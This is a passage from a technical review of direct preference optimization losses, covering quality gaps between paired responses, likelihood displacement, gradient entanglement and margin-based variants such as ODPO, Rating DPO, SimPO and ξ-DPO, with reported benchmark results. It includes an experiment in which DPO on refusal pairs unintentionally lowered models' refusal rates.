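In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma 2 model already preference-trained on UltraFeedback and gave it another round of DPO on the same dataset. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate, without the length correction, fell from 49.6% to 40.6%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 47.6 to 40.4. MT-Bench barely changed. The average over six academic tests rose from 57.8 to 58.8, so the trade-off was the opposite of the one in NVIDIA's example. Adding the response scores to the prompts turned the losses on the chat benchmarks into gains, which suggests that the model could still learn from the dataset.

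Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Omni-DPO* that putting heavy weight on clear pairs can also cause overfitting when the model already fits them well.

### Changing the gap but not the winner

Several experiments have compared training sets of equal size but with different quality gaps. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Its AlpacaEval 2 results got worse as the gap shrank. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, with gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. The resulting models satisfied 83.2%, 82.9% and 80.9% of the constraints in SysBench, which tests how well models follow system instructions. Nearly all of the decline came between gaps of 2 and 1.

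Neither experiment kept the preferred responses the same. This matters because pairs with large gaps tend to have better preferred responses, which help regardless of the gap.

Pan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the quality gap. They built pairs from UltraFeedback, then kept each preferred response and replaced the dispreferred one with a better or worse response. They also built sets with worse preferred responses but similar gaps. The quality scores below come from a reward model, and higher (less negative) scores are better. Each win rate is averaged over three training runs.

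| Average score of preferred responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

With the same preferred responses, widening the gap raised the win rate by only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. With the gap held near 3.5, better preferred responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points. Much of the apparent benefit of clear pairs in the less controlled experiments could therefore come from their better preferred responses. The damage from poor preferred responses is also largely separate from the neglect of the gap, since a pair scored 9 and 8 has the same gap as one scored 2 and 1.

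Even the smallest average gap in this experiment, 1.34, was far from a tie. If the reward model's scores are in Bradley–Terry units, a gap of that size means the better response would win 79% of comparisons. The test therefore does not show how much harm comes from the pairs that GPT-4 scored as equal.

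## Why can the preferred response lose probability, and is the ignored gap to blame?

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and dispreferred responses a probability of 0.30 each, which leaves 0.40 for all other responses. After some DPO training, the preferred response has fallen to 0.20 and the dispreferred one to 0.01. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are log(0.20/0.30) = −0.41 and log(0.01/0.30) = −3.40, so their difference z is 3.0 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05. The loss is now very low even though the model produces the preferred response less often than before, and responses that nobody compared have a total probability of 0.79.

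Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term "likelihood displacement" for cases like this, where the preferred response's probability falls while the preference loss improves. It is easy to miss because the usual measures of progress only compare the two responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, defines accuracy as how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other one's, so the model above would have perfect accuracy.

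Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### One equation for two probabilities

In the example, z = 3 only requires the preferred response to be 20 times as probable as the dispreferred one. Probabilities of 0.57 and 0.03 satisfy that (after rounding), as do 0.20 and 0.01, or 0.002 and 0.0001, and the DPO loss is the same for all of them. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe this as one constraint on two unknowns. The two probabilities can rise together only until they sum to 1, but they can keep falling together toward 0.

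Even a loss that aimed for the true quality gap could let the preferred response lose probability. The clear pair in the running example has Δ = 3, so z = 3 would minimize this loss in all three cases. For the close pair, with Δ = 0.5, the preferred response should be about 1.65 times as probable as the other. Probabilities of 0.20 and 0.12 meet that target, although both are well below 0.30. Asadi and colleagues' argument applies both to IPO, whose target is finite, and to losses that take their targets from measured scores. Specifying the gap between every two possible responses would determine their probabilities, because they must add up to 1, but a preference dataset usually has only two responses per prompt.

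Fisch and colleagues proved that this freedom allows bad minima when the target is infinite. In the single-label setting described earlier, a model minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every dispreferred response zero probability and every preferred one any probability above zero. It can therefore put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the training data. The proof doesn't establish how often training ends up in such a minimum.

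Asadi and colleagues add a second equation, which lets one of the two probabilities rise only if the other falls. If training had to keep their sum at 0.60, the only solution with z = 3 would be 0.57 and 0.03.

### Why training often takes the downward route

The explanation for the downward movement begins with the bracket in the DPO gradient. Let $g_w$ be the direction in which a change of parameters raises the preferred response's log probability fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the dispreferred response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the changes in the two log probabilities are proportional to

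$$\text{preferred: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l \qquad\qquad \text{dispreferred: } g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero and the preferred response gains probability. But if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their product is 1.6, the preferred response changes by −0.6 and the dispreferred one by −2.4. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 1.8. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement.

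The weight βσ(−z) multiplies both changes equally. So when a pair is trained alone, a loss that used Δ only to adjust this weight would change how fast the preferred response loses probability, but not whether it does.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, computed the product for UltraFeedback's test pairs using a Llama 3 model after SFT, and found that it was positive for 71.4% of them. A pair's own first step lowers the preferred response's probability only if the product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, so this would happen for at most 71.4% of the pairs.

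Razin and colleagues looked at what the shared directions consist of. Before choosing each token, a language model summarizes the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own list, and the better that list matches the hidden embedding, the higher the token's score. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two tokens' lists, which cancels out what the tokens share, including most of their negative meaning.

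In an invented example of this effect, "No" is preferred to "Never", and each token has two numbers. The first measures negation and the second measures how ordinary the word is as an answer. "No" is at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points toward ordinary answers and away from negation. If the probabilities start at 60% for "No" and 20% for each of the others, moving the hidden embedding by half of this difference changes them to 28% for "No", 3% for "Never" and 69% for "Yes".

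Razin and colleagues saw something similar in real models. They used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, and trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Because they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, neither long responses nor conflicts between training pairs can be the cause. The results were much the same when they replaced DPO with IPO, so a finite target didn't prevent displacement in practice either.

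For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Unlike an ordinary similarity measure, it gives two identical responses a score of zero. This is correct because the bracket in the gradient is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The score is positive only when $H_l$ extends further than $H_w$ in the direction of $H_w$. In practice, high-scoring pairs often have a longer dispreferred response.

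To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by their CHES scores. Without exception, the higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose.

Arka Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed the drop in probability to pairs that differ by only a few tokens, such as a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit. After the digit, the two texts contain the same words in almost the same context. The loss raises the probability of those words in one text and lowers it in the other, so the preferred response gains little probability and may lose some. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation by ranking pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and found that it did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback.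 Their result is evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but weaker evidence about datasets that, unlike UltraFeedback, consist mostly of near-copies.

Fisch and colleagues also found, in a toy model that ignores word order, that the problem is worse when the two responses are similar. In one example, the preferred response is "the mixture is toxic" and the dispreferred one is "the mixture is safe". Only "toxic" and "safe" differ, so training pushes only their parameters apart. Eventually the most probable four-word text is "toxic toxic toxic toxic", and the preferred sentence is less probable than it was at the start.

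The preferred response can also lose probability because of how training redistributes what it takes from the dispreferred one. Suppose the next token has four options, at 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the 1% option. The gradient raises the scores of the other three in proportion to their current probabilities. After one large step, the leading option has 80%, while the second and third have fallen to 14% and 6%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is strongest when the dispreferred response was already unlikely. That is often the case at the start of offline training, because other models wrote the responses, and further training makes the dispreferred response even less likely. If the preferred response isn't the model's most likely one, its probability eventually falls too.

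### When training to refuse made a model refuse less

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, the preferred response was the one a reward model scored higher.

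DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness on unsafe requests, but in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training therefore mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the probability the refusals lost went to compliant responses.

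The team then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either type alone also reduced refusals.

### How much of this is due to the missing gap?

In the refusal experiment, ignoring the quality gap is probably partly to blame. Two refusals of the same request are usually about equally good, and choosing the winner at random instead of with a reward model led to similar results. DPO has no target for the gap, so it kept pushing the two responses' probabilities apart. A loss with a target near zero for those pairs would have done little to separate them.

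The same reasoning applies to the squeezing effect. DPO keeps lowering the probability of the dispreferred response even when the gap between the two responses is already larger than it should be, and each further decrease moves probability toward the model's most likely text. A finite target would eventually stop this, but possibly too late. At β = 0.1, even z = 0.5 requires a very large change in the ratio of the two probabilities, and the preferred response can lose a lot of probability during that change.

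A gap-aware loss could also make displacement worse. A solution with one wrong digit is nearly identical to the correct one as text, but far worse in quality. The loss would set a larger target for this pair, so training would push harder on the kind of pair that Pal and colleagues worried about. Conversely, two equally good explanations by different models may have little text in common. Pushing them apart is mostly wasted effort, but it needn't lower the probability of the preferred one.

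There is little direct evidence on how often responses that are close in quality also have similar representations. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES rather than by GPT-4's scores, so their result doesn't show whether the harmful pairs were also close in quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) plots the similarity of hidden states against the difference in reward-model scores for 300 pairs from the same dataset. However, it matches every response in a pool of 200 with every other, so almost all of its pairs combine responses to different prompts, and it uses cosine similarity rather than CHES. An experiment that varied the quality gap while holding the CHES score fixed would show whether the gap itself matters.

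In the previous section's translation experiments, adding near-ties kept the model closer to the reference model, which suggests that closeness in quality doesn't cause large displacement by itself.

### Losses that protect the preferred response

Filtering by CHES discards most of the training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that the discarded pairs may still be informative. For pairs whose two responses are about equally probable under the reference model, their method tries small random changes to the trained model's output layer. It checks which changes make the preferred response more probable and the dispreferred one less probable, then combines the results into an update. They report better win rates than existing methods on several model families.

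Most other remedies change the loss so that the preferred response's own probability matters. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses, DPO's z is $r_w - r_l$.

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response, multiplied by a coefficient α. *Rethinking DPO* points out that this term can easily dominate the DPO loss. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT term pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and its push doesn't weaken as z grows.

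Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which replaces z with $z - \lambda\max(0, -r_w)$, subtracting a penalty when the preferred response drops below its reference probability. The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response stays at or above that probability, so a model can still move all of the dispreferred response's probability to responses outside the pair.

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, replaces z with $r_w - f\,r_l$, where f is slightly below 1, so that lowering the dispreferred response's probability reduces the loss by less.

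*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probabilities under the trained model (weight λ) and the reference model (weight 1 − λ). With λ = 0.5, this average can't fall below half the reference probability, which limits how much the model can lower the loss by suppressing the dispreferred response. If the loss never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability.

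*BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces z with the smaller of $r_w$ and $-\alpha r_l$. Each step then trains only on whichever response is lagging behind.

The table applies these losses to the opening example and to the alternative with the same z but no displacement.

| Loss (β = 1) | Start: 0.30 and 0.30 | Displaced: 0.20 and 0.01 | Not displaced: 0.57 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
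| DPO plus supervised loss, α = 1 | 1.90 | 1.66 | 0.61 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| BPO, α = 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

DPO assigns the same loss to both outcomes, whereas every remedy assigns a lower loss to the second. Only BPO gives the displaced outcome a higher loss than no training. None of these losses uses the quality gap Δ, so if a pair close in quality and a pair with a clear difference had the same probabilities, each method would assign them the same loss.

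The remedies protect the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a version of DPO with a supervised term and found that the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of dispreferred responses fell to −14.2. A very large gap therefore doesn't have to lower the preferred response's probability. The study had no run without the supervised term, so it can't show how much of the stability came from that term. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

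Better protection has brought mostly modest gains in performance. *Rethinking DPO* trained Qwen models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions:

| Training loss | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO plus supervised loss | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 |

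Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

BPO has the most impressive headline figures, but most of its lead over DPO comes from one small benchmark. On five mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 41.0% after DPO, 44.9% after DPO-Positive and 46.7% after BPO. On one of the five, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the model scored 6.7% after DPO and 30.0% after BPO. Those seven extra correct answers account for 4.7 of the 5.7 points between the two averages. A version of the model trained only with SFT averaged 44.4% across the five benchmarks, so DPO was a weak baseline here.

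### When the fall is harmless

A preferred response is only one wording of an answer, so a model can become less likely to write it without getting any worse. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, one of the largest drops they saw. Most of the notable gains in probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues think this displacement is often benign in general instruction training, because DPO tends to work well there.

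DPO-Shift can nearly eliminate the fall in the preferred response's probability. With f = 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on UltraFeedback's preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. (Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more probable.) But MT-Bench scores did not improve at this setting. Llama 3 scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and Qwen 2 scored 6.875 with both methods. Other settings did somewhat better than DPO, but smaller values of f, which protect the preferred response more, mostly did worse. With f = 1.05, which pushes harder on the dispreferred response, Llama 3 soon produced unreadable text.

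Displacement that is harmless early in training may become harmful later. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with SquaredPO, a loss they derived by replacing the KL penalty. They trained a Llama 3 model to summarize Reddit posts, making four passes through the data. They trace displacement partly to the KL penalty, because the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. That restricted penalty is smallest when each of those responses has about 37% of its reference probability. The penalty behind SquaredPO is smallest when the probabilities equal their reference values. In effect, SquaredPO raises β for a response as its probability falls.

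After one training pass, the preferred responses had lost more probability under DPO than under SquaredPO, but the two models scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. DPO's win rate against the original model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. SquaredPO's new penalty also changes other aspects of training, so the comparison can't prove that the preferred responses' loss of probability caused DPO's decline.

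## What does a margin in the loss change?

None of the remedies for likelihood displacement uses the quality gap. The most direct way to use it is to subtract a margin from the implicit reward gap z inside the loss, so that a clear pair needs a larger z than a close pair to reach the same loss. Amini and colleagues call their version DPO with an offset (ODPO). Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(z-m), \qquad m=\alpha\, f(\text{score of preferred} - \text{score of dispreferred})$$

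Here m is the margin, f is any increasing function, and α sets how strongly the margin affects the loss. When α = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's. Training takes no longer than with DPO.

### A threshold on noisy rewards

Amini and colleagues derive the loss by adding independent random noise to each response's implicit reward. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, so the preferred response has the higher noisy reward with probability σ(z). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, and maximizing that probability gives DPO. ODPO instead maximizes the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher by more than m, which is σ(z − m). If z and m are both 3, the preferred response has the higher noisy reward 95% of the time, but it is higher by more than 3 only half the time,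 so the loss is still 0.69.

Khorasani and colleagues point out that this is not the probability of the label the annotator gave. In an exact model of strength labels, each category has a lower and an upper boundary. Suppose annotators say "slightly better" when the noisy difference is between 0 and 1. The probability of that label is σ(z) − σ(z − 1), which is highest at z = 0.5 and then falls because a stronger label becomes more likely. A margin loss has no upper boundary, so training keeps pushing z up even for pairs labeled "slightly better".

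### More emphasis on clear pairs, but no ceiling

A margin changes the weight on a pair's gradient from βσ(−z) to βσ(m − z). If each margin in the running example equals the true gap, m is 0.5 for the close pair and 3 for the clear one. The table shows the resulting weights without the factor β.

| Current z | DPO, either pair | Close pair, m = 0.5 | Clear pair, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
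| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 0.047 |

The clear pair starts with about 1.5 times the weight of the close one, and the ratio rises toward 12 as z increases. A positive margin gives any pair more weight than it would have under DPO, at every z, so close pairs count for less only relative to clear ones. If a batch contains equal numbers of clear and close pairs, with texts that are otherwise alike, the close pairs' share of the initial push on the model falls from 50% to about 40%.

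With a margin, the loss for both pairs still approaches its minimum only as z → ∞. With one label per pair, the slope is −σ(m − z), which is negative for every finite z.

A margin changes how fast z grows. Suppose the model trains on each pair separately and the bracket in the gradient has the same fixed size for both. By the time the clear pair reaches its true gap of z = 3, the close pair has reached about 1.6, more than three times its true gap. DPO would have brought both to about 1.3 in the same time. With further training, both values keep growing and their difference approaches 2.5, the difference between the margins. The model learns how much clearer one pair is than the other, but z overshoots the true gap in both.

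A positive margin leaves the bracketed term in DPO's gradient unchanged, so it only speeds up any likelihood displacement that a pair's own gradient causes.

### Experiments with log offsets

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the log of the score difference, with α = 1. If the score difference is g, the loss becomes log(1 + g e^(−z)), and the starting weight, again without β, is g/(1 + g). A difference of 1 gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO. A smaller difference gives a negative offset and a lower starting weight than under DPO, such as 0.33 for a difference of 0.5 and 0.09 for a difference of 0.1. These offsets therefore restrain close pairs, although the loss still reaches its minimum only as z goes to infinity.

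The first task was to make GPT-2 Large write positive movie reviews. A sentiment classifier scored two sampled continuations of each prompt, giving negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. ODPO therefore concentrated on pairs with one positive and one negative review, which had a starting weight of at least 0.5, compared with at most 0.33 for pairs with two positive or two negative reviews.

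Amini and colleagues trained with 14 values of β from 0.1 to 5, then compared how positive the reviews were and how far each model had moved from its starting point. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is better on one measure without being worse on the other. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, every point on the front came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs 66% did. These are the averages at β = 0.5:

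| Training pairs | Sentiment, DPO | Sentiment, ODPO | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.32 | 18.73 |

The second task was to make the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo write less toxic continuations of prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, whereas ODPO cut it by almost half and accounted for every point on the Pareto front. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did much better, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%. The scores again came from a classifier. If they were plain probabilities, no difference between them could exceed 1, so no offset could have been positive.

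For the third task, summarizing Reddit posts about relationships, the scores were people's ratings on a seven-point scale. A difference of one point gives an offset of 0, and the largest possible difference of six points gives about 1.8. The model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters, and the training data covered 20,000 posts. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 test posts at five sampling temperatures, from 0 to 1. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts the standard error is about five points, so only the 62% result differs clearly from an even split. Of the three tasks, the evidence is weakest in this one, where score differences were at least one point and the offset was therefore never negative.

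An ablation on the 5,000 sentiment pairs also suggests that the negative offsets helped. Using the raw score difference, which makes every offset positive, still beat DPO, but the models reached a sentiment score of 0.8 only at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with 0.4 for the log version. In another ablation, with 7,500 pairs, α = 1 gave the highest scores, and smaller values kept the model closer to its starting point.

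None of these experiments gave every pair the same offset or shuffled the offsets among the pairs. Either test would have helped separate the effect of basing the offset on the quality gap from the effect of having an offset at all.

Khorasani and colleagues re-ran ODPO in September 2026 on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people marked the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They also tested a simpler margin proportional to the marked strength. A reward model compared the results with DPO's on 800 prompts:

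| Model | ODPO's win rate against DPO | Proportional margin's win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 54.8% |

Only the 54.8% figure has a 95% confidence interval that excludes 50%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the team did not retune every baseline exhaustively, so a better margin setting might produce larger gains. Still, these gains are much smaller than the sentiment and toxicity results suggest.

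### Adding ratings to learned preferences

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, arrive at a margin by a different route. They start from the reinforcement learning objective behind DPO, but the reward has two parts. One is r, which the model must learn from the labels. The other is $\hat r$, a rating that a person or judge model has already supplied. The objective is to maximize

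$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The new coefficient β₁ expresses trust in the ratings, and a smaller value means more trust. As in DPO's derivation, the best model has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\Big)$$

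Solving for the part of the reward that the labels must supply gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where ρ* is again the response's probability under the best model divided by its probability under the reference model. The remaining steps are the same as for DPO and give the Rating DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(z-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat\Delta\Big)$$

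Here $\hat\Delta$ is the preferred response's rating minus the dispreferred response's. The loss is the ODPO loss with the raw rating gap as the score difference and α = β/β₁. In the main experiments, β and β₁ were both 0.1, so α was 1 and the margin equaled the rating gap.

The derivation implies that z should equal the learned reward gap plus the margin. To check this, suppose many annotators label the pair and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The margin is m when a label favors the higher-rated response and −m when it favors the other one. If the better response is also the higher-rated one, and a share η of the labels favor it, the average loss is lowest where σ(z − m) = η, which means z = Δ + m. When the margins equal the true gaps, the best z is twice the true gap, which is 1 for the close pair and 6 for the clear pair.

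Doubling z in this way has the same effect on the optimal model as halving β in DPO. Viano and colleagues therefore evaluate the trained model in their main theorem using an objective whose KL penalty has strength ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is 0.05 when both coefficients are 0.1. So if the ratings and labels measure the same quality, a comparison with DPO at the same β also compares two penalty strengths. Amini and colleagues dealt with this problem in the sentiment and toxicity tasks by trying many values of β.

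Adding the two gaps makes sense when the ratings measure something the labels leave out. Suppose annotators choose the more helpful response, a separate rating measures safety, and the developer wants both. If response A is more helpful by 0.5 but response B is safer by 3, the best z for A over B is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The model should favor B, even though annotators choose A 62% of the time. If the labels and ratings both measure overall quality and the developer chose β on purpose, adding the gaps counts the same quality twice.

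When annotators mark the strength of their own preferences, the margin is always positive for the response they chose. If every annotator marked a strength equal to the true gap, the best z would be about 0.66 for the close pair and 5.9 for the clear one.

There is also a statistical argument for adding ratings. The theoretical bound on DPO's error grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This is plausible because a pair that people judge the same way 999 times in 1,000 will rarely produce the dissenting labels needed to estimate its quality gap. Accurate ratings supply that information directly. Viano and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β₁, the bound for Rating DPO depends on the smaller of DPO's error and the error in the ratings.

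However, their proof covers only models for which z minus the margin stays within a fixed range, which sets an upper limit that the loss itself lacks. The same paper notes that a log-sigmoid loss does not penalize a model for overshooting the margin, and reports better results for a Llama and a Mistral model after adding a penalty that helps keep z in range.

### The same margin for every pair

A margin can also ignore quality completely. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and use the average log probability per token, so that a response's length has less influence on its reward. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are these averages for the preferred and dispreferred responses, the loss is

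$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\gamma\big)$$

The margin γ is the same for the explanations of ice and the answers about bleach. Meng and colleagues usually got good results with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1, the margin corresponds to a difference of 0.4 in average log probability. At that difference, the preferred response's tokens are typically about 1.5 times as probable as the other's. In sports uses of the Bradley–Terry model, a constant like γ represents home advantage, and here it always favors the dispreferred response.

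Removing the constant margin γ lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral base model, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for a Mistral model that already followed instructions. Because γ contains no information about quality gaps, losing such information can't explain these drops. If a gap-dependent margin beats DPO in an experiment, that therefore doesn't prove the gap was useful unless the experiment also tests a well-tuned constant margin for comparison.

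A larger γ is not always better. As Meng and colleagues raised it, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The average log probability of preferred responses also fell. Meng and colleagues suggest that a large margin improves the ranking but makes the probabilities less well calibrated.

Some margins vary between pairs for reasons unrelated to quality. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a larger margin for responses that the reference model finds improbable, with a constant margin as a simpler option. *AlphaDPO* (2024) bases each pair's margin on how training has changed the two responses' probabilities relative to the reference model. DPO's loss can also be written with a margin of this kind, because it subtracts β times the reference model's log-probability difference between the two responses from β times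 the trained model's difference. For both pairs in the running example, this margin depends on how probable the texts were before training, and the better response could easily be the less probable one.

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that γ is hard to choose because its effect depends on β and on the dataset. They trained a small model with SimPO on two kinds of data, which they call low-gap and high-gap. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap data, but only changed it from 31.5% to 30.2% on high-gap data. However, they used β = 2 for the low-gap data and β = 10 for the high-gap data. Measured in average log probability, the margin is γ/β, so it fell from 3 to 0.5 on low-gap data and from 0.6 to 0.1 on high-gap data. The low-gap model may have done so badly at γ = 6 simply because its margin was five times as large.

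Their own method, ξ-DPO, removes β by using a ratio:

$$q=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}, \qquad \text{loss}=\big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-q)\big]^2$$

Log probabilities are never positive, so q is always between −1 and 1. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2, for example, q is 0.4/2 = 0.2. With a margin ξ of 0.35, the pair falls short by 0.15 and the loss is 0.0225. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so once q passes ξ, the gradient almost disappears and training barely pushes the pair further apart. The margins of ODPO, Rating DPO and SimPO do not have this effect.

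Fan and colleagues give every pair in a dataset the same margin, ξ, so it still doesn't reflect how far apart the two responses in each pair should be. They compute q for every pair under the initial model and set ξ to a high percentile of those values. They use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model built the dataset, because they expect such a model to distinguish responses of similar quality, and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. Across four datasets, ξ ranged from 0.28 to 0.90. The median q was about zero in each dataset, so the initial model gave the preferred response the lower average log probability about half the time.

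On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO's length-corrected win rates were 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's in four settings. On a database-query task with checkable answers, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 69.0% and 68.7%. ξ-DPO uses LeakyReLU to nearly stop training on a pair once it passes the margin. Without it, the squared loss pulled pairs back whenever q exceeded ξ, and one Llama model's win rate dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%. Setting ξ too high, at the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th on the same data, cut the win rate to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Fan and colleagues suggest adjusting ξ for each pair as a next step.

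## What changes when the loss aims for the measured gap?

A loss with a margin keeps falling as the implicit reward gap z grows, so minimizing it always favors a larger gap. A loss with a target gap is lowest at a finite value of z, which differs from pair to pair, and rises on either side of it. The best-known example is reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA used after DPO in training Nemotron-4.

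### A target probability for each pair

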